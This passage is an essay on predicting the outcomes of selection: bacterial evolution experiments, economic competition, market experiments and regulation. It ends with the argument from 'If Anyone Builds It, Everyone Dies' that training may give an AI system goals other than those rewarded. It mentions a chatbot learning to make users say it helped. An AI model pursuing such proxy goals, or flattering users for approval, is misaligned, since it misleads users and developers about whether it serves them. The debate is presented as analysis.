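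Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) reports that all twelve populations at first changed in some of the same ways. Their cells became larger, the coiling of their DNA changed, and they began growing almost as soon as they reached fresh medium, whereas their ancestor took about an hour. The team had expected each beneficial mutation to drive its competitors extinct, but found that branches with different mutations often coexisted for long periods.

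To measure fitness, the researchers mix an evolved population with a reference strain and compare how fast the two grow. After 40,000 generations the evolved bacteria were growing roughly 1.65 times as fast as their ancestor under these conditions, and the improvement had slowed down a great deal. Two simple curves fitted the slowdown well. With t as the number of generations, they were

hyperbola: fitness = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4,431)

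power law: fitness = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

The hyperbola has an upper limit of about 1.70, whereas the power law rises without limit but reaches only about 2.25 after a million generations.

Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested both curves with more than 1,100 new competitions. They used nine of the populations, because the other three no longer suited the standard method. The gains, averaged over the nine, were:

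| Generations | Hyperbola | Power law | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Both together | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

The team had fitted both curves to data from the first 50,000 generations, so only the middle row falls entirely outside the period used for fitting. In that row, the hyperbola's prediction was clearly too low, while chance differences between the populations could account for the power law's error. Over the whole period, even the power law's prediction was somewhat too low. In an earlier, more demanding test, the researchers fitted the curves to the first 20,000 generations alone. The power law accurately predicted the next 30,000, while the hyperbola's predictions were too low.

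Both curves predicted the right direction, and a forecast that said only that fitness would keep rising would have been right for all nine populations. The curves differed on how much further it would rise. Trusting the hyperbola would have been the same mistake as taking the long stall near 2.37 in the matrix multiplication records to mean that progress was almost over.

The power law's success does less to explain why fitness rises in this way. Lenski and colleagues describe a model that produces such a curve because lineages with different beneficial mutations compete, and because each mutation helps less in bacteria that are already fit. But *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing curve alone does little to distinguish between rival models, including some in which mutations do not affect each other's benefits. A forecaster can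 extend the curve without knowing which model is right, as long as the conditions in the flasks stay the same.

A biologist must also keep to one measure of fitness. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) shows that researchers who measure a mutant's advantage per generation can rank a set of mutants differently from researchers who measure it per growth cycle. Two laboratories can therefore mean different things when they predict that the fitter strain will win.

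### The flask that learned to eat citrate

The medium in the flasks has always contained citrate, which helps the bacteria take up iron. *E. coli* cannot normally feed on citrate when oxygen is present. In 2003, after about 31,000 generations, one of the twelve populations began to feed on it. With a large food supply to themselves, the citrate users multiplied until the flask was visibly cloudier.

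Biologists could not have predicted from the fitness trend that this flask would evolve the ability to use citrate, or when. To find out whether this was a stroke of luck that could have happened in any population at any time, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski restarted evolution from frozen samples taken at different points in the population's history. In 2008 they reported finding no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 samples from the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from generation 20,000 onwards did sometimes evolve the ability again, though still rarely. The team concluded that some earlier mutation, of no obvious importance when it happened, had made the later step possible.

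History therefore mattered here, unlike for the sex ratio. A biologist who knew only the ancestor and the medium had no good reason to expect citrate users within any particular period. If she had also known at generation 20,000 what the replays later showed, she could have given that flask better odds than the others, but she still could not have predicted when citrate users would appear.

*Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* reports a different experiment, in which *E. coli* had citrate as its only source of carbon. Several citrate users arose independently within 12 to 100 generations, through the same type of genetic changes as in Lenski's experiment. Critics and defenders of Lenski's interpretation have argued over whether this makes the original event less remarkable, a dispute that Taylor, in *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, considers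 more about semantics than science. The two findings are compatible. When glucose is available, bacteria can do well without citrate, so many other improvements compete with this one. When citrate is the only food, nearly all other improvements stop mattering, so predicting what selection will favour is almost the same as predicting what will evolve.

The original experiment is still running. It returned to Michigan State University after 7,000 generations in Texas. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that the team revived the bacteria there at generation 82,000 on 10 September 2025 and had frozen the samples for generation 82,500 by late November. The other eleven populations still could not use citrate when the experiment passed 80,000 generations in August 2024.

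In *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026) studied three proteins that control genes by binding to short stretches of DNA. For each protein, they measured how strongly about 30,000 different DNA sequences regulated a gene. They found thousands of peaks, meaning sequences that no single small change would improve. Most peaks were weak, but evolution by small improvements could reach the rare strong ones more often than chance would suggest. Evolution from the same starting sequence could end at many different strong peaks. A biologist could therefore have some confidence that strong regulation would evolve, but would have little idea which sequence would produce it.

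By contrast, *Full-length genomes evolve in parallel in a long-term evolution experiment* (Regoes, 2026) reports that some complete genomes evolved independently in separate populations of a virus that infects bacteria. The experiment followed four populations for 412 generations and traced more than 80,000 genomes, of 884 distinct types. The populations mostly ended up with different mixes of types, but simulations showed that the same genomes recurred too often for chance to explain. The virus has a tiny genome and mutates quickly, so it has fewer possible mutations than most organisms and each occurs more often.

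### A moth and a mole-rat

Biologists have occasionally predicted a particular kind of animal before anyone knew of it. In 1862 Darwin described an orchid from Madagascar, *Angraecum sesquipedale*, that keeps its nectar at the bottom of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long. He predicted that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue that could extend 10 to 11 inches (about 25 to 28 centimetres). In 1903 Walter Rothschild and Karl Jordan described a hawkmoth from the island with a tongue of about the right length, and named it *praedicta*.

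Darwin could be so specific because he could measure the flower's tube. The orchid attaches its pollen to a moth that pushes its head into the flower to reach the last of the nectar. If the tube were too short, the local moths could drink without touching the pollen, and a moth whose tongue was too short would go hungry. The two lengths therefore have to match closely, which made tongue length a stiff direction, as defined in the previous section. Darwin had no comparable evidence about the moth's colour or wing shape and did not try to predict them.

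In the 1970s the zoologist Richard Alexander asked why no mammal was known to be *eusocial*, living as termites do in colonies where a few individuals breed and the rest work for them. He reasoned from the termites' way of life that a eusocial mammal would need a nest safe from predators, with room to expand as the colony grew and plenty of food within reach. He suggested a burrowing rodent that ate large underground tubers, in a part of the tropics where the soil bakes hard. When he described this hypothetical animal in a lecture in Arizona in 1976, Terry Vaughan, who was in the audience, told him it sounded exactly like the naked mole-rat of East Africa. Jennifer Jarvis, who was already studying mole-rats, showed in 1981 that a single female does the breeding in each colony.

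Alexander had an argument about what a eusocial mammal would be like if one existed, but much less reason to think that one did, since evolution might never have produced it. Darwin had more reason to think his pollinator existed, because he had the orchid and something had to be pollinating it. Both men were predicting what biologists would find among animals that had already evolved, which is easier than predicting what will evolve next.

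These two predictions are famous because they came true, so they can't show how often such predictions succeed. They do show that a specific prediction in biology needs a known fact that nearly every workable solution has to fit, such as the length of a tube or the demands of living in a colony.

### Scriven: explanation without prediction

In 1959 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued, in *Explanation and Prediction in Evolutionary Theory*, that biologists can explain the past satisfactorily even where they could not have predicted it. He was attacking the view, associated with Carl Hempel, that explaining an event and predicting it require the same facts and laws. One of his examples was paresis, a form of paralysis that only people with untreated syphilis develop. Syphilis explains why a patient has paresis, but most people with untreated syphilis never develop it, so a doctor who knew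 only that someone had syphilis should have predicted that they would not get paresis.

Scriven thought that evolution could often be explained afterwards but not predicted. If a flood covers an island and only the animals that can swim survive, a biologist can explain why they survived, but nobody studying the animals beforehand could have known that the flood was coming. Similarly, researchers can now say a good deal about how the citrate users arose, but none of it would have let anyone forecast them in 1988.

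But Scriven allowed that biologists can make conditional predictions, such as that swimmers will probably do better if there is a flood. Such a prediction is empty only when nobody can tell whether its condition holds. Hamilton's formula is conditional on the number of females sharing a host, which an observer can count. The power law is conditional on the contents of the flasks, which Lenski and his successors have kept the same for decades. Scriven's argument is a good reason not to expect unconditional forecasts of particular results in a changing world, but it does not show that evolutionary theory makes no predictions. Prediction can also come before explanation, as in the E. coli experiment, where a curve forecast fitness well while its explanation was still in dispute.

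### Gould and Lewontin: a story for every trait

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that biologists tended to divide an organism into separate traits and invent an adaptive purpose for each. If one story failed, biologists tried another, and they seldom considered that a trait might have no purpose of its own. Gould and Lewontin compared such traits to spandrels, the tapering triangular spaces that form where a dome rests on rounded arches. The spandrels of St Mark's in Venice hold mosaics that fit them beautifully, but nobody built the arches to make room for the mosaics.

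One of Gould and Lewontin's examples was a study of mountain bluebirds by David Barash. Barash placed a stuffed male near a nest while the resident male was away, once before the female had laid her eggs and twice afterwards. The resident attacked the model, and to some extent his mate, much more on the first occasion. Barash interpreted this as an adaptation, because a rival threatens a male's paternity only before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the bird might simply have learned that the model was harmless. An experimenter could test this by showing some males the model for the first time after laying. Those males should mostly ignore it if Barash was right, but attack it if the drop in aggression came from learning.

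The criticism applies to any forecaster who chooses the target after seeing the result. Sober's extreme example is John Arbuthnot, physician to Queen Anne, who noticed in 1710 that London had christened more boys than girls in each of 82 years. Arbuthnot calculated that if boys and girls were equally likely, the probability of this was less than one in 2^82. He concluded that God made more boys because more of them die young, so that the numbers would be even at the age of marriage. Sober replies that nobody has independent evidence of what a designer would want. Many insect species have far more females than males, and a defender of Arbuthnot could say that God wanted that too.

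Hamilton's theory is a good answer to Gould and Lewontin because its criterion was fixed in advance. It measures a mother's success by her number of grandchildren, and anyone can use that to calculate what share of sons she should have before looking at any wasps. If Werren's latecomers had produced the same share of sons however many eggs they added, a biologist could not have rescued the prediction by deciding that they were aiming at something else. Most traits offer nothing so easy to calculate, and an explanation of what such a trait is for is a hypothesis that someone still has to test.

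Even sex-ratio theory can be defended against some contrary evidence unless biologists measure parental investment separately from the sex ratio. If a species has two daughters for every son, a defender of Fisher can say that each son must take twice as much investment as each daughter. Basolo also warns that a population can have equal numbers of males and females without being at Fisher's equilibrium. In platyfish, mothers stop investing in their young at birth and fathers contribute nothing after mating, and Basolo's laboratory experiments found no difference between the investment in a son and in a daughter. A lasting ratio of two to one in that species would therefore have counted against the theory.

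## What competition lets economists predict

Competition selects firms by profit, much as natural selection selects organisms by fitness. But firms and their customers also make plans, which depend on what each happens to know. The economist Friedrich Hayek concluded that economists can predict the general form of market outcomes, but not most of the particulars.

### Hayek's pattern predictions

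Hayek called this kind of forecast a *pattern prediction*. It describes some general features of a structure that will form, but nothing specific about the individual parts. He set out the idea in a 1964 essay, "The Theory of Complex Phenomena", and returned to it in his Nobel lecture.

*The Pretence of Knowledge* (Hayek, 1974) gives the example of a ball game between players of roughly equal skill. Anyone who knows the rules of various games can soon tell which game it is and what kinds of moves to expect. They can't predict the score, because they would also need to know how alert each player was, and the state of each player's heart, lungs and muscles, at every moment of the game, and nobody can collect those facts.

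Hayek thought economists were in the same position. They can say under what conditions a market will reach *equilibrium*, meaning prices at which people want to buy as much as others want to sell. They can't say what those prices will be, because the prices depend on things that only the participants know, such as that a baker's oven is about to fail or a farmer's field has flooded. Hayek accepted that economists' equations would give every price if someone could fill in all the numbers, but he agreed with Vilfredo Pareto, a founder of mathematical economics, that it was absurd to suppose anyone could.

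A physicist can predict how a gas will behave from statistics about its molecules, without facts about each one. Hayek argued that statistics are not enough when the outcome also depends on how the parts are connected. Two towns might have the same number of bakeries and the same average income, yet a broken millstone could double the price of bread in one of them because all its bakeries buy flour from the same mill. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* points out that Hayek's view also implies that the theory itself may leave things out, in which case even an economist with all the data could not work out the particulars.

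Hayek insisted that pattern predictions can still turn out false. His example in the 1964 essay was the theory of evolution, which doesn't predict which species will appear next. But it would count against the theory if horses suddenly began to give birth to foals with wings. In the Nobel lecture he applied the idea to unemployment, which he blamed on wages and prices that were out of line with demand in different industries. He said this account would be false if wages rose generally, the quantity of money stayed constant and unemployment did not follow.

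That does rule something out, but Hayek also admitted that no statistics could show how far actual wages were from the ones that would keep everyone in work. An economist who can't measure that gap can always blame it for unemployment. Hayek still rejected the rival theory that higher total spending reduces unemployment, though he conceded that it had better quantitative support. His general case for pattern predictions seems sound, but predicting less does not make a theory more likely to be true.

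### Predicting which kinds of firm survive

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) showed how an economist could predict the effects of a change without predicting what any firm would decide. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which had petrol stations. An economist who knew which road had petrol could predict that soon only the travellers on it would still be moving. If the petrol then moved to another road, travellers stranded there could set off again, and the pattern of travel would change although nobody had changed route.

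Alchian applied the same reasoning to a rise in wages. Suppose two kinds of firm make the same quantity of the same product each week, with these costs:

| | Ten workers, few machines | Six workers, more machines |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total cost when each worker earns 100 | 1,500 | 1,600 |
| Total cost when each worker earns 150 | 2,000 | 1,900 |

If a week's output sells for 1,650, both kinds of firm make money at the lower wage. If wages rise to 150 and the output then sells for 1,950, only the firms with more machines make money. As the others close, the average number of workers per firm falls. Every manager could truthfully tell an interviewer that the wage rise had not led them to change their workforce. The economist's forecast would still be right, because it was about the set of surviving firms. Alchian concluded that asking managers how they make decisions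 could not show whether economists' analysis of costs was correct.

The forecast has limits. A firm survives if it makes some profit, and for that it only has to be better than its actual rivals. Alchian compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if they all loaf. Competition also can't select something that nobody has tried. If every firm in the example had used ten workers, the wage rise would have hurt them all without shifting the industry towards machines. Firms that improve by trial and error may also get stuck, because the steps towards a better method would first lower their profits.

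Long survival also does not prove that a firm is well run. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Before crediting a century-old company with foresight, one would need to know how many companies started out with it and what risks they took.

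Economists have drawn opposite lessons from Alchian's paper. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists praise it for reviving their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profits. Alchian thought economists could still use their theory of costs to work out which firms would survive, as long as they did not assume that managers used it too. He was much more doubtful that firms would end up doing what they would have chosen with perfect foresight.

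### Leaves that seem to seek the sun

Milton Friedman went further in a 1953 essay on method, which defended the assumption that firms maximise their returns. He imagined that each leaf on a tree tried to get as much sunlight as its neighbours allowed, knew the physics of light and could move at once to any free position. The tree would then have more leaves on its south side than on its north, but the difference would be smaller where something shaded the south side. Real leaves grow in roughly this pattern. Friedman did not think it mattered that leaves know no physics, because his hypothesis was only that they are placed *as if* they did. In his view, firms likewise behave as if they had calculated the most profitable course, because those that depart too far from it lose money.

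A short hypothesis like this is useful because it replaces a long list of rules about trees in fields, in forests and on hillsides, and it also covers trees that nobody has examined.

The objection is that "as if" leaves out the mechanism, which matters when conditions change. Suppose someone puts up a screen on the south side of a tree in July. Leaves that could move would be on the other side by evening, but a real tree adjusts only as new leaves grow. The hypothesis may be right about the eventual pattern and wrong about the next few weeks, and someone who knows that leaves can't move can predict where it will fail. Friedman agreed that a hypothesis has to specify the circumstances in which it works. The example suggests that the leaves' inability to move helps specify them, though he claimed it would not.

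After a wage rise, the average number of workers per firm might fall because managers buy machines or because firms with too few machines go bankrupt. An economist who only wants to predict the average in ten years, with nobody interfering, can ignore the difference. But if the government lends money to every failing firm, it will prevent the fall caused by bankruptcies and may have little effect on the fall caused by managers buying machines. An economist advising on the loans therefore has to know which is happening.

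Friedman's appeal to selection also proves less than he needed. Alchian's race shows that a firm can survive on far less than the highest possible profit if its rivals do no better.

### Smith's classroom markets

Hayek thought economists could not predict prices because they lacked the facts. In a laboratory, the experimenter can supply those facts and check whether the theory works when they are known. In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, Smith (1962) reported ten such tests, most of them with undergraduates.

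Smith divided each class at random into buyers and sellers of an imaginary good and gave everyone a card with a number that nobody else could see. A buyer's card showed the most she could pay for one unit, and a seller's card showed the least he could accept. Anyone could raise a hand and call out a price, and anyone on the other side could accept it. The two traders then dropped out until the next trading period, when everyone started again with the same cards. Each period lasted five to ten minutes.

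The first test had eleven buyers and eleven sellers, with each group's limits running from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. At a price of $2.00, six buyers are willing to buy and six sellers are willing to sell, so theory predicts six trades at $2.00. The students did not know this because each could see only one card. Their average price was $1.80 in the first period and $2.03 in the fifth, and the typical distance of prices from $2.00 fell from about 24 cents to 7.

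The cards also allowed a different result. As Smith pointed out, the $3.25 buyer could have traded with the $3.25 seller, the $3.00 buyer with the $3.00 seller, and so on. All eleven pairs would then have traded, at eleven different prices, and nobody would have gained anything.

Prices moved strongly toward the predicted level in eight of the ten tests, even when they started a long way from it:

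| Test | Predicted price | Average in first period | Average in last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $1.80 | $2.03 |
| 2 | $3.425 | $3.47 | $3.42 |
| 4 | $3.10 | $3.53 | $3.32 |
| 6 | $10.75 | $5.29 | $10.90 |
| 7 | $3.40 | $2.12 | $3.34 |

Test 4 was one of the exceptions. Every seller had the same limit, $3.10, so selling at the predicted price would have earned them nothing. They held out for about 20 cents more, and the price hardly moved when Smith gave the buyers new cards that reduced demand. He suspected that the students had too little reason to trade for no profit. When he later repeated the design with real money, including five cents for each completed trade, the market settled by the second period, and in the third every trade was at $3.10.

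In test 8, Smith changed the rules so that only sellers could call out prices. He expected this to keep prices high, and in the first period it did. But the early buyers saw others pay much less, and refused high offers after that. The average price fell to $2.12, below the predicted $2.25. When Smith let buyers call out prices again, the average returned to about $2.25.

These results support Hayek's diagnosis, because an economist who could see all the cards usually predicted the price to within a few cents. But the economist also needed to know who could call out prices and whether a trade with no profit was worth making. In an earlier experiment by Edward Chamberlin, students walked around and bargained in pairs. Gjerstad and Shachat report in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that prices in that experiment were volatile and the traders achieved only part of the possible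 gains.

### Traders who bid at random

Smith's students were trying to make a profit. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested whether that was necessary by replacing the people with "zero-intelligence" traders, computer programs that chose their prices at random. Each simulated market had twelve traders and an auction much like Smith's. Some programs could name any price from 1 to 200. Others had what Gode and Sunder called a budget constraint, which kept buyers from bidding more than the good was worth to them and sellers from asking less than it cost them. Neither kind remembered or learned anything.

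Gode and Sunder measured *efficiency*, the traders' total gains as a share of the largest total possible. The constrained programs averaged at least 97 per cent in each of five markets, about as well as human traders. The unconstrained programs did much worse, and in one market they achieved less than half of the possible gains.

Smith's first test shows how random bidding can do so well. The largest possible total gain is $7.50, which the traders achieve if the five buyers with the highest limits trade with the five sellers with the lowest. If the $1.75 buyer takes the place of the $2.25 buyer, the total falls by only 50 cents, to 93 per cent of the maximum. A buyer with a much lower limit would reduce the total more, but is less likely to make a bid that any seller accepts. Traders who could still gain from a deal also keep naming prices until the period ends.

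Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency came from the structure of the auction and did not depend on the traders' motives or intelligence. Sunder (2022), in *Importance of Being Intelligent*, still attributes it to the rules and structure of markets. Gjerstad and Shachat object that the constraint is not a market rule. A buyer can bring more money to a market than the good is worth to her, and the organisers cannot know what it is worth to her. The constraint instead stops every program from trading at a loss, and so imposes a minimal form of self-interest.

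The objection seems right, since the programs without the constraint did badly in the same auction. But refusing losing trades is not enough on its own. If every buyer in Smith's test traded with a seller who had the same limit, nobody would lose money, but the total gain would be zero. The auction makes that arrangement very unlikely. The details of the auction also matter. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated Gode and Sunder's results and found that the results depended crucially on a previously unnoticed assumption about the trading rules.

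Gode and Sunder reported that prices in their constrained markets converged toward equilibrium, but Gjerstad and Shachat found that prices swung widely in every period. In a typical period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 for the random programs, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for programs that used a simple rule to learn from past bids and trades.

Replacing people with random programs resembles the test that distinguished Kasparov from the pinball. The forecast that traders will achieve nearly all the possible gains still holds when the traders are random programs, so its success is no evidence that traders are optimising. But the forecast that prices will settle down fails, so it depends on traders learning something, though apparently not very much.

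Random traders can also help explain results that equilibrium theory gets wrong. In laboratory experiments, a price ceiling affects a market even when it is above the equilibrium price, such as a $2.50 limit in a market heading for $2.00. Equilibrium theory predicts that such a ceiling should have no effect. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, found that a model with zero-intelligence traders accounted for many of these effects, though not all. The model can do this because it describes how trades come about, whereas equilibrium theory describes only the outcome they should reach.

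### Why competition can make prices unpredictable

In Smith's test 7, someone who knew all the cards could have predicted that the price would rise from $2.12 toward $3.40. Nobody could profit from knowing this, because Smith did not let traders buy in one period and sell in another. When traders can do that, anyone who expects a higher price tomorrow will buy today, which pushes up today's price until the expected gain is gone.

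Paul Samuelson worked out the consequence in 1965. Let V be what an asset will eventually be worth, and let E₀ and E₁ stand for the best estimates that people can make with today's and tomorrow's information. If each day's price P is the best estimate of V, then

P₀ = E₀[V] and P₁ = E₁[V]

E₀[P₁ − P₀] = E₀[E₁[V]] − E₀[V] = 0

If competition keeps an asset's price equal to the best current estimate of its value, the expected change in price is zero, because anyone who expected to raise their estimate tomorrow should raise it now. Economists can therefore predict that nobody will be able to profitably forecast which way prices will move.

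The qualification is needed because the price can still be much more likely to move in one direction than the other. Suppose a contract will pay $100 if a regulator approves a drug tomorrow and nothing otherwise, and the chance of approval is 90 per cent. Today's price is $90. It will probably rise by $10 tomorrow, but it has a one in ten chance of falling by $90, so the average change is zero. A forecaster who predicted a rise would usually be right but would make no money on average.

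The derivation leaves out interest and any extra return investors demand for taking risks, so it does not contradict the long-run rise in share prices. It also assumes that the price is the best available estimate, and Samuelson warned that his theorem did not prove that actual markets work well.

Researchers have found many apparent exceptions, called *anomalies*, in which some feature of a company seems to predict whether its shares will do better or worse than others. If competition works as Samuelson's argument requires, an anomaly should shrink once investors can read about it. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff tested this in a 2016 paper on 97 published predictors of share returns. For each one, they calculated the return from buying the shares it implied would do better and betting against those it implied would do worse.

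They compared each predictor's returns over three periods. Returns were 26 per cent lower between the end of the original study's data and its publication than in the study itself, and 58 per cent lower after publication. A predictor that earned 1 per cent a month in the original data would therefore have earned about 0.74 per cent between then and publication, and 0.42 per cent afterwards.

McLean and Pontiff treated the 26 per cent drop before publication as an upper limit on how much of the original return was a statistical accident, because few investors could have read about a predictor by then. They attributed the further drop of 32 percentage points to trading by investors who had learned of the predictor from the research. After publication, the returns for different predictors also moved together more closely, as one would expect if the same investors were trading on many of them.

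An economist could have predicted that published anomalies would shrink without knowing which investors would act on them. Predicting how much they would shrink would have been harder. On average the anomalies did not disappear, and the remaining returns were larger among shares that are risky or expensive to trade. Anomalies in those shares are harder to exploit, so competition reduces them less.

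### Heavier cars in Japan

A regulator who changes a rule changes which designs are profitable, much as moving the petrol changed which of Alchian's travellers could keep going. Koichiro Ito and James Sallee studied an example in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018). Japan's fuel-economy standards lowered the target in steps for heavier cars. Under one schedule, a petrol car weighing 1,016 to 1,265 kilograms had to travel 16 kilometres per litre, but one weighing 1,266 kilograms had to travel only 13.

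Suppose a carmaker has a model that weighs 1,250 kilograms and travels 14 kilometres per litre. The carmaker could spend a lot on a better engine or add 16 kilograms to the car. The extra weight would make the car use slightly more fuel, but the car would now meet its target.

Ito and Sallee found far more models just above the weight thresholds than just below them. To estimate how many models carmakers had made heavier, they worked out what a smooth distribution of weights would have looked like and counted the excess over it at each threshold. They concluded that the policy had made about 10 per cent of cars heavier, by an average of about 110 kilograms. Heavier cars burn more fuel, which the policy was meant to save, and are more dangerous to other people in a crash.

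When the government introduced a new schedule with different thresholds, the clusters moved to the new thresholds. This is evidence against other causes, such as a popular engine size that happened to produce cars of the original weights.

A regulator could have predicted the clusters from the text of the rule by assuming that carmakers would look for the cheapest way to comply. This forecast requires no knowledge of any particular car, and a smooth spread of weights would have counted against it. The regulator could not have worked out from the rule alone which models would gain weight or how many. That depended on what it would cost to make each car heavier or more efficient and on how buyers would react, and carmakers knew much more about both. Even the effect on average car weight was uncertain, because a carmaker can also save fuel by making a car lighter, as long as the car stays above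 its threshold.

A car can meet its target by gaining weight, so someone could have correctly forecast that carmakers would meet the standard without foreseeing the problem. To predict whether the policy would save fuel, the regulator had to consider what else would satisfy the rule as written. Cars had already clustered at the old thresholds when the government introduced the new schedule, but the new schedule still set targets in steps.

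## From the training score to the goals a trained system acquires

Japan's carmakers were already pursuing profit when the government wrote its fuel-economy standards, and the standards changed only how they pursued it. Training also shapes what an AI system pursues. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that knowing exactly what the training rewarded isn't enough to work out what goals the system will end up with. Their best-known argument for this is about food.

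### Calories, ice cream and sucralose

The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has five steps.

1. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who took in plenty of calories.
2. It did so by giving them a taste for sweet, fatty and salty food, which was usually nourishing where they lived.
3. When people learned to make new foods, they did not simply choose whatever had the most calories. They made ice cream, and some of them now sweeten their food with sucralose, which has practically no calories.
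4. Someone who had studied only the selection pressure would not have predicted this, and might have guessed that people would love raw bear fat with honey and salt flakes.
5. Developers know what they reward an AI system for, much as that observer knew what selection rewarded. So they can't tell what the system will pursue once it has options that its training did not include.

Soares summed up the lesson on the podcast Clearer Thinking as "You don't get what you train for."

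The last step moves from people to AI systems, so it matters why selection gave us a taste for sugar instead of a desire for good nutrition. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, uses squirrels to explain this. A squirrel that stored nuts as part of a plan to pass on its genes would need a brain that understood winter, eating and mating. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive many winters before any animal had such a brain, and a simple urge to hoard was enough. Beavers have a similar shortcut. They plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore visible leaks that researchers have silenced.

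Yudkowsky and Soares expect *gradient descent*, the algorithm that adjusts an AI system's parameters, to work the same way, strengthening whatever most easily improves the score. They also point out that a chatbot's training data do not clearly separate "do what helps the user" from "do what makes the user say it helped". Even a system that planned far ahead could learn either.

The squirrel's difficulty seems less serious for a language model, which is trained on a great deal of text about helping people before it is rewarded for being helpful. In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier…*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human data make human concepts more likely to matter to an AI, but they think this helps very little. They compare it to monkeys at typewriters, which are far more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than all of Shakespeare but will still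 fail to produce even that act. But monkeys type at random, and it is disputed whether training resembles a random choice among goals.

*Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…* uses an online poll that Yudkowsky and Soares ran to show how far people have drifted from what selection rewarded. The poll asked whether people would pay $1 for a million children around the world to each be born with one of the respondent's chromosomes. About 49 per cent of more than 1,500 respondents said no. At $10,000, only 30 per cent said yes. Yudkowsky and Soares equate the offer with having about 21,739 children, because a person has 46 chromosomes. But a child gets only 23 from each parent, so the offer is worth about 43,000 children, which makes the refusals more striking. They advise against taking the poll too seriously, since the respondents were Yudkowsky's Twitter followers and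 the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

Ice cream and sucralose support different conclusions. An observer who knew about the selection pressure could have forecast that people would like sweet, fatty food, and ice cream is sweet and fatty. That forecast of direction was right, and only the predicted food, bear fat, was wrong. But an observer who expected people to seek calories would have had no reason to expect them to buy a sweetener without calories. The argument about AI depends on cases like sucralose, because if developers could rely on a trained system to pursue some version of what they wanted, they might not mind being unable to say which version.

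### A jar of bear fat

In 2025 a blogger at Inkhaven, a residency for writers, bought a jar of bear fat and served it to other residents with honey, salt flakes, bread and crackers. About ten people came, and six of them filled in a survey, rating the bear fat and ice cream out of 10. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat, and one gave both full marks. Each food averaged 8.5.

The blogger warned that the respondents had chosen to come and stayed long enough to answer. They were also comparing a novelty, made with expensive honey, with their memory of ice cream. The fat was rendered, whereas Yudkowsky had specified raw fat. Still, the survey suggests that the imaginary observer's guess about what people would enjoy was better than the book implies.

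Yudkowsky replied that the dish was not a popular supermarket treat. Other readers thought an observer could have predicted its unpopularity too. Bears are dangerous, breed slowly and don't live in herds. They also eat some meat, and roughly nine-tenths of the energy in food is lost at each step up the food chain, so a species that wanted an easy source of fat would get it from plants or grazing animals. One reader added that cream is easier to digest in quantity than pure fat, because its fat is already dispersed in water. The same reader concluded that ice cream was predictable all along, and that the observer in the story hadn't tried very hard.

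Others objected that it is easy to find reasons for ice cream in hindsight. One asked whether the reader could make an equally good prediction about some part of the living world they did not yet know. The reader replied that this was the wrong test, because nobody has to predict ice cream from a million years away. People domesticated cattle thousands of years before they ate much ice cream, so an observer who kept watching would have had plenty of time to revise the forecast.

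The charge of hindsight seems right, since nobody wrote down a prediction of ice cream beforehand. Such predictions are possible, as Alexander showed with the naked mole-rat, but he had termites to reason from. The comparison with driving in fog is a good answer as long as developers can see what a system is becoming and can still change it. Yudkowsky thinks they may get only one chance with a superintelligence, in which case they would need to foresee much more of what it will become.

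Another reader noticed that the practical explanation undermines the example. If people liked bear fat best and ate ice cream only because bears are hard to farm, they would switch to bear fat as they became richer and better equipped. The observer's forecast would then get more accurate as people gained power, while the argument about AI requires it to get less accurate.

### Breeders and tigers

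The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because developers can see that something is going wrong and change the training. He argues that people bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly across the whole present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the breeding programme carefully, it might not break down until their descendants were far more capable than anyone alive.

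A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation behind the book, argued in a personal reply that developers can shape only the traits they check. The staff member compared this to the evolution of tigers, which are bright orange because deer and other prey can't easily tell orange from green. Selection made tigers hard for prey to see but left them easy to see for any animal with colour vision like ours. Even dog breeders, who start with a familiar animal and know what they want, produced bulldogs and pugs that struggle to breathe, and an AI system can vary in many more ways than a dog can.

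Breeders don't always get what they intend. Bulldog breeders selected for a flat face and got it, but the dogs also had trouble breathing. The breeders could see this side effect, and could have bred for easier breathing as well if they had cared enough. The tiger is a more worrying case. Gazelles can't tell orange from green, so a gazelle breeding tigers would never find out that they were orange.

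Developers can also specify behaviour in far more detail than breeders, who choose which animals reproduce. A developer can supply billions of examples of what a system should do in particular situations. One participant in the debate remarked that nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English, but that training has produced language models that write it.

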